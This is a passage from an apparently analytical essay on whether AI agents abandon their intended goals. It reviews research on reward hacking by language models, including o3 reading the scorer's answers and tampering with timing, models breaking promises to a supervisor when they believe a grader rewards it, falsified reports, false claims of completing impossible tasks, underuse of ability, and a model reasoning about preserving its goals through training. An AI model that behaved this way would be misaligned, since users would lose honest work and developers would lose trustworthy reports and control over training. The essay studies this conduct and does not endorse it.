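The patches were in new locations in every arena, so these agents were combining knowledge of the current arena with something they had learned in training, which a frozen Q-table can't do. Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that networks can show planning-like behaviour without an explicit model of the world. They also describe a way to check this by using the network's memory state at one moment to predict where the agent had been or would go.

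In some experiments, the researchers also trained the network to report its own position, and agents without this training did worse in large arenas. Some of the spatial information may therefore come from this training. An agent's memory of where food is also doesn't show whether it is seeking food itself or the reward for staying well fed.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an agent's behaviour and searched for goals inside its network. They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it walk to a goal square, one step at a time. Rotating the grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no statistically significant difference to how well it did. The agent therefore passed a version of the moved-destination test, although its prompt specified the goal.

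The agent did less well with a useless object that looked like part of the task. When it needed a key to open a door, it always fetched the key and reached the goal. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key lying on one of them 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of attempts on these grids, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without the key. The key attracted it a little, as keys did in Langosco and colleagues' mazes, but it usually still reached the goal.

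Arghal and colleagues also trained separate programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. They recovered rough maps that included the positions of the agent and the goal, and they also recovered plans several steps long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with these maps.

This is better evidence for the information condition than for the guidance condition. The goal's position was in the prompt, so it isn't surprising that a probe could find it inside the model. The match between the maps and the moves suggests that the model uses this information. The evidence would be stronger if researchers changed the goal's position only in the internal map and the agent then walked to the new position.

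### An agent that infers the designer's goal

A designer could also build the agent to try to work out her goal. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She writes a reward for targets, grass and dirt, and tests it on maps that contain only these. Later the robot encounters lava, which her reward doesn't penalize, so a robot that follows the reward as written may drive into it.

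Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write a reward the better that reward works, by her own standards, in the world she had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × T)

T is the expected true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training world, and β represents how good Alice is at choosing rewards. The robot uses these with Bayes' rule to update its initial beliefs about how likely each possible true reward is. No path in the training world crosses lava, so the true reward for lava doesn't affect T, and the robot learns nothing about whether Alice minds lava. It then chooses the path with the best worst-case result across the true rewards it considers possible, which takes it round the lava.

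In simulations, this robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had only raw measurements of each square and no way to label lava. Both robots did worse when Alice based the reward on a classifier that knew only her three kinds of terrain. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for a target, which misled the literal robot. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because it had to use a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels. The method also can't find the right reward if that reward isn't among the possibilities it considers. And because the robot plans for the worst case, it avoids anything unfamiliar, even something good such as a pot of gold.

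We can apply the same reasoning to the worked example at γ = 0.99. Suppose the designer chose the given reward with a road in mind on which the agent can't turn back. There the reward takes the agent straight to the goal, which is the right result whether she wants it to arrive or just to make progress. The agent therefore has to treat both as possible when it comes to a road with a loop:

| Plan | Return if only arriving counts | Return if only progress counts | Worst case |
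|---|---|---|---|
| Circle for ever | 0 | 50.50 | 0 |
| Go straight to the goal | 9.80 | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Make three passes, then go to the goal | 8.69 | 8.37 | 8.37 |

Circling forever is the worst of these plans. The best is to make three passes and then go to the goal, an odd but safe compromise. Asking the designer would be more sensible, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be an important use of their method.

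The method wouldn't help if the designer had chosen the reward for a road that already had the loop. The agent would assume that her reward works well there, see that it leads to circling, and conclude that she probably wants circling. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled in the environment they had written its reward for, so the method might have led to the same wrong conclusion about their goal.

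Still, an agent of this kind can fail at the designer's goal as a goal of its own. The robot that chooses its path by estimating Alice's wishes fails by its own standard if it misjudges them and drives into lava, whereas the literal robot does nothing wrong by its only standard when it does the same. The first robot has failed at Alice's goal but hasn't abandoned it. It could also overrule her goal, however, for example if someone added a bonus to its calculations that outweighed its estimate of her wishes.

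An agent can fit the description without a deep network. One agent's possible rewards were simple weighted sums of features, and it planned its path explicitly. The CoinRun agent had a deep network and 200 million steps of training, yet it behaved almost the same whether or not the coin was visible.

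## Does telling a language model the goal make the description apt?

The CoinRun agent could see the coin, but nobody told it that the goal was to reach it. A language model, however, receives its task in words. When a programmer asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) to speed up a slow function, the request is part of the model's input. The model has also trained on a lot of writing about programming, so it may well be able to explain what the programmer wants.

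Suppose the programmer supplies some tests, and the agent passes them without solving the problem. It might tamper with the tests, or write a program that works only on the tests. This isn't a reward loop, because the agent does it once and stops, but people describe it the same way, saying that the agent pursued passing tests instead of the intended goal. Developers often train coding agents by reinforcement learning with a reward for passing tests, so an exploit that went unnoticed in training would have earned full reward.

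An agent has abandoned the intended goal only if it has information about the goal that can guide its actions, it is able to reach the goal, and something else determines what it does. With a language model, we also have to ask whose goal we mean.

### Three intentions

Randløv and Alstrøm chose the bicycle's destination and also wrote its reward. For a coding agent, "the intended goal" could mean any of these:

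- the user's request, in this case a faster function
- the developer's wider aim, which usually includes doing what users mean and not deceiving them
- what the training reward scored, in this case passing tests

The training reward is an intention only in a loose sense. Someone chose to score tests because passing them usually indicates that a program works, not because they wanted it to pass by any means.

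An agent that tampers with the tests fails the user and the developer but does what training rewarded. If a user asks for fake test results to show a client, an agent that supplies them fulfils the request but goes against the developer's aim. So an agent can abandon one of these goals while serving another.

Training has also usually ended by the time a language model cheats on a test. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation. The circling bicycle, by contrast, collected its bonus on every lap. A model that cheats may be repeating a habit that training rewarded, or acting on some idea of what a grader would like.

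### Did the model know what the user wanted?

METR gave several models tasks in software development and AI research, after testing the tasks on people to make sure the instructions were clear. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on a large set of tasks called HCAST. On a smaller set, RE-Bench, it cheated in roughly 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks it cheated every time. The model could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which may have helped it find exploits and made it more likely to try them. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

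In one run, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed, and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" each time.

METR contrasts this with the racing boat, whose agent had no general knowledge of what the objects represented or how people meant the game to be played. It couldn't have known it was exploiting anything, so it fails the information condition, while o3 seems to meet it, at least for this task.

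On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit fit the user's intention. METR suggests a model might treat a test as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale. Thaman thinks models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. If a model really believes an exploit is what the user wants, it has misjudged the user's goal rather than abandoned it.

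Asking a model afterwards may also prompt it to consider the user's intention for the first time, just as a person may see what was wrong with an action only when asked about it. The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence of what it considered. According to Rogero, a METR report from May 2026 found that agents sometimes ignored instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions in their reasoning. These agents had the relevant information when they chose what to do.

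Not every exploit by a language model involves such knowledge. In 2026 several versions of ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to Rogero's summary of OpenAI's explanation, the company had trained a model with a reward meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, but it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then trained later models on some of those answers, which strengthened the habit. On this account, the models need not have known what OpenAI wanted and chosen goblins instead. They resemble Carl, the courier who takes whichever turns have been well rewarded.

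### Could not or did not?

To check the ability condition, we need to know what the agent could have done.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compared how well models performed with how well they could have performed if they had used all their abilities. Their measure is

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

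A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, so even a model with poor abilities can score 1. A score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To estimate the model's ability, they first asked it only to find the height of a block. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it estimated heights as accurately during the larger task.

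Suppose three blocks are 6, 8 and 10 centimetres tall. A tower of two blocks picked at random averages 16 centimetres. If the simulation predicts 17.8 centimetres and the model averages 17.2, the model scores (17.2 − 16)/(17.8 − 16), or about 0.67, which means it used only about two thirds of the ability it could have used.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure each several times, and then built a tower without doing so. The tower was not the best one available. Prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities would allow.

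This is good evidence of "did not" rather than "could not", but it assumes that the model understands how the smaller tasks fit together and tries at least as hard on them as on the large one. Everitt and colleagues checked the records and found that the models nearly always had the right idea. They also found that the length of the text the model had to handle didn't explain the decline.

A model that fails to use its full ability hasn't necessarily abandoned the goal, because it may just be careless. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far models pursued the goal in the prompt. They mention that developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would compete with careful measuring. If that is why Gemini stopped measuring, then this training did override the goal of building the tower.

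To apply the measure to the coding agent, we have to choose what counts as performance. If we use the test score, a successful exploit could raise GD to 1 or higher, because the agent scores more than we would predict from its ability to do the task without cheating. If we use how well the program does what the user asked, the same run might score close to 0. So the agent can be fully directed towards one of the three intentions and hardly at all towards another.

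METR didn't measure ability in this way, but in one of its examples o3 could probably have submitted an honest attempt, though perhaps a slower one. o3 explained in a comment in its program for the graphics chip that the program looks up the scorer's answer if it can find it and otherwise runs a real computation.

For other exploits, it is more plausible that the agent could not do what was intended. Rogero reports that models that don't cheat on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. In an extreme case, OpenAI has tested agents on impossible programming tasks, which they may falsely claim to have completed. An agent that does this can't have abandoned the solution, since no agent could have reached it. But it could have admitted failure, so it may still have abandoned the developer's aim of honesty.

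### Does the request make a difference?

The tabular agent's lamp showed what the designer wanted, but the agent circled whatever its colour. We can run a similar test on a language model by changing what the prompt asks for. METR did this on a RE-Bench task where o3 often cheated. It added various instructions to the prompt and ran the model 20 times with each, counting how often o3's first response described a plan to cheat:

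| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With so few runs, differences of two or three could easily be chance. The instructions, like the lamp, had little effect. Human testers could earn money for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. They had easier ways to cheat, though, such as starting the clock late.

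However, this was one task, and METR picked it because o3 often cheated on it. On HCAST, METR found cheating in less than 1% of runs. The user's request usually guides what these models do, since otherwise they would be useless as programmers. So the guidance condition, which requires only that the information *can* guide the agent, looks easier to meet for a language model than for any of the agents discussed so far. It is harder to show that the request had any influence in the runs where the model cheated.

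Another approach is to leave the bad behaviour in the training data and change the prompts to request it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on answers to simple Python problems. Each problem came with one test, and each answer cheated by building in the result that the test expected. For some copies of the model, they added an instruction to every training prompt, such as a request for code that works on the given test and fails on everything else. They then removed the instruction and gave the models new problems, checking each answer against the visible test and two hidden ones.

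The copies trained with the instruction cheated less and solved more problems than the copies trained without it. With two of the four instructions, the trained model did better than the original, although every answer in its training data was a cheat. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the model could still learn correct Python from these answers, while the instruction kept it from picking up the habit of cheating. They found similar benefits in three other settings, where the training data taught models to rely on a misleading clue in restaurant reviews, agree with a user's wrong arithmetic, or write abusive replies.

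A Q-table could produce part of this result. Suppose the lamp in the worked example is red, meaning "please circle", throughout training, and the designer then switches it to green. The agent has learned to circle only when the lamp is red. Its entries for green are still at their starting values, so it has no preference for circling under green. The table doesn't represent what red means, and a blue lamp would have worked just as well.

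For the language models, the meaning of the instruction did matter. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one not to write any code in C#, worked much worse. In the restaurant setting, where the misleading clue was whether a review mentioned ambience, an instruction that named food or shoe size instead also worked much worse. In four of the five cases they examined, instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to protect better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

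Wichers and colleagues had their models imitate finished answers, whereas *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking, applied the method to two models trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the prompt included a sentence stating that the scoring program had a loophole. The models exploited the loophole nearly 100% of the time and almost stopped once the sentence was removed. Because the sentence both revealed the loophole and seemed to permit its use, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the hint from the effect of permission.

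### What else the model learns

The same exploit can teach a model different things depending on what the prompt allows. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that learned to cheat in the kind of reinforcement learning it uses for its products. Rogero reports that learning to cheat drastically increased other unwanted behaviour, including deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research. Further training on human feedback removed the problem from casual chats but not from more complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better. The model could still cheat for reward, but this was less likely to lead to the other unwanted behaviour.

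Whether the prompt permitted the exploit affected how the language model behaved in quite different situations. A designer's approval can't have that effect on a tabular agent, because such an agent doesn't generalize between states.

One explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating reinforces acting against someone's wishes when the prompt asks for a working program, but reinforces following an unusual instruction when the prompt permits cheating. If this is right, the difference between what someone asked for and what the model did must play some part in the model's processing, because it affects what the model learns.

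*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a related method, describes inoculation more modestly. On its account, the instruction changes which prompts the model associates with the rewarded behaviour, and since those prompts don't occur in normal use, nothing triggers the behaviour. This would explain why cheating stops when the instruction disappears, but it doesn't directly explain why permission to cheat on programming tests should also reduce sabotage. One possible explanation is that the model learned from human writing that people who cheat without permission tend to do other bad things. Rogero notes that researchers still poorly understand why the method works, and that it has gaps.

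### What prevails over the request?

If a model knows what the user wants and could do it but does something else, we still need to know what it is following. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested one possibility, the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards. They used versions of o3 saved at several points during its reinforcement learning, before OpenAI gave it any safety training.

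They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished. The documents describe only these preferences, never how an AI model behaves, so they give the model no behaviour to copy.

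Both copies then took a test in which the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and can complete the task only by breaking the promise. Each combination had about 300 runs:

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader wants the task finished | Promise broken when the grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

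Believing that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by about 68 in the late version. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second test, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

They also examined two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat by altering test files. This time the invented documents were about harmless points of programming style, such as which of two equivalent ways of building a list the grader preferred. Training to cheat raised the effect of the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits, which suggests that the models had learned a general tendency to satisfy graders as well as particular tricks.

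The late version of o3 therefore meets the fourth condition, since its beliefs about the grader outweigh its beliefs about what its developer wants. It is less clear that the developer's wishes had any influence of their own. When the leadership wanted honesty and the grader didn't reward it, the late version broke its promise about as often as it had before reading any of the documents. When Højmark and colleagues set the leadership against a fictional European law, included as a control, the gap on questions of style was small. Their method measures how much one authority counts relative to another, so it can't distinguish two authorities that count equally from two that don't count at all.

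Whether "overruled" is the right word depends on this difference. If the two-table agent's task table had contained only zeros, its shaping table would have had nothing to overrule. With respect to its developer's wishes, the late version of o3 is probably somewhere between that case and the original two-table agent.

In one of its transcripts, the model seems much more like Ben, who knew about the customer and preferred the money. The model recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, and concluded that it should report that it couldn't do the task. It then predicted that the grader would fail such a report, and broke its promise, describing this as "explicit deception". Højmark and colleagues warn that they chose their transcripts for being striking.

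In other transcripts, the model seems to act like Anna, who set out to deliver her parcel and gave up. Rogero quotes an OpenAI model's reasoning during training. The model noted "Still timeouts", proposed a way to skip the real computation, and ended with "Let's hack." This suggests it had been trying to make its program fast enough. If so, it dropped the user's goal partway through a single task.

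### Is it only learned text?

One objection to relying on these transcripts is that a language model learns from human writing to produce plausible text, and a person who had just cheated would plausibly answer "no" when asked whether the user would approve. The model could therefore give the same answer even if the user's intention played no part in its choice. If so, its remarks about intentions would be like the sticker inside the thermostat, which shows the right temperature but doesn't control anything.

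The information matters if it affects what the model does, even though the model learned it from other people's words. Ben learned about the customer the same way.

Some of the evidence supports the objection. In March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI described how o3 wrote more and more about graders, rewards and oversight during reinforcement learning. In one environment, where the model could give a safety board a false copy of its private answers, this reasoning became more common and more varied, but the model misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. They also couldn't tell directly from the model's reasoning why it took a misaligned action. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" changed meaning during training, so even the topic of the reasoning was sometimes hard to make out.

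Inoculation can also depend on changes in wording that barely affect the meaning. In the arithmetic setting, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective. Before training, the small model in their Python experiment didn't cheat more when instructed to, probably because it had not been trained to follow instructions. Inoculation still worked on it, so an instruction can evidently affect what a model learns even if the model wouldn't have followed it before training.

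The experiments of Højmark and colleagues are the best reply to the objection, because they don't rely on the model's statements. The researchers changed a model's belief and measured how its behaviour changed. They kept the new belief out of the prompt, since a model might recognize a stated preference as a test and respond to the test instead. The method identified the right authority in most tests on models that they had deliberately trained to please a user, a grader or OpenAI's leadership, although it was less reliable for the model trained to please users. The results may not generalize, because the trend over training comes from a single run of one family of models. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in other ways.

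Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, which found that the model's internal activity differed between environments that were easier to exploit and those that were harder. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This suggests that the representation was guiding the model, whether or not the model wrote about graders. The study of GPT-OSS-20B's internal maps did not include this kind of intervention.

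However, this evidence mostly shows that a language model can represent what a grader rewards and act on it, which a tabular agent can't do. It doesn't show the same for what the user or developer wanted. Inoculation is better evidence about that, because permission to cheat changes what a model learns, but it doesn't show what influenced the model when it cheated. A more direct test would be to find the model's internal representation of the user's intention, change it during a task, and see whether the model becomes more or less likely to cheat.

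The absence of reasoning about the grader isn't reliable evidence either. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, OpenAI found that the share of runs with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of this reinforcement learning and the model's release. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to stop writing about the grader.

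### A model that tries to protect its developers' goals

In the cases above, something else influenced the model's actions more than its idea of what its developers wanted. That idea seems to have had more influence on the language model that Højmark and Newman (2026) describe in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. While reading transcripts from standard tests at Apollo Research, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. It sometimes considered that a misaligned action could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests did not mention training or future models.

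In these examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended. If this reasoning does guide the model, it could later drop or overrule its developers' goal, or its best guess at that goal. It could also guess wrong and protect a goal its developers never had, much as the robot that estimates Alice's wishes can drive into lava by misjudging them. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals.

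Their evidence is GLM-5.3's written reasoning, so the objection about learned text applies here too. Their best guess is that this reasoning developed from earlier reasoning about graders and rewards during reinforcement learning. GLM-5.3 might therefore be protecting what it predicts a grader would reward, and describing that as its developers' intentions because that is the accepted description. Researchers could test this with invented documents in which the developers want one thing and the grader rewards another, and see which of the two GLM-5.3 tries to preserve.
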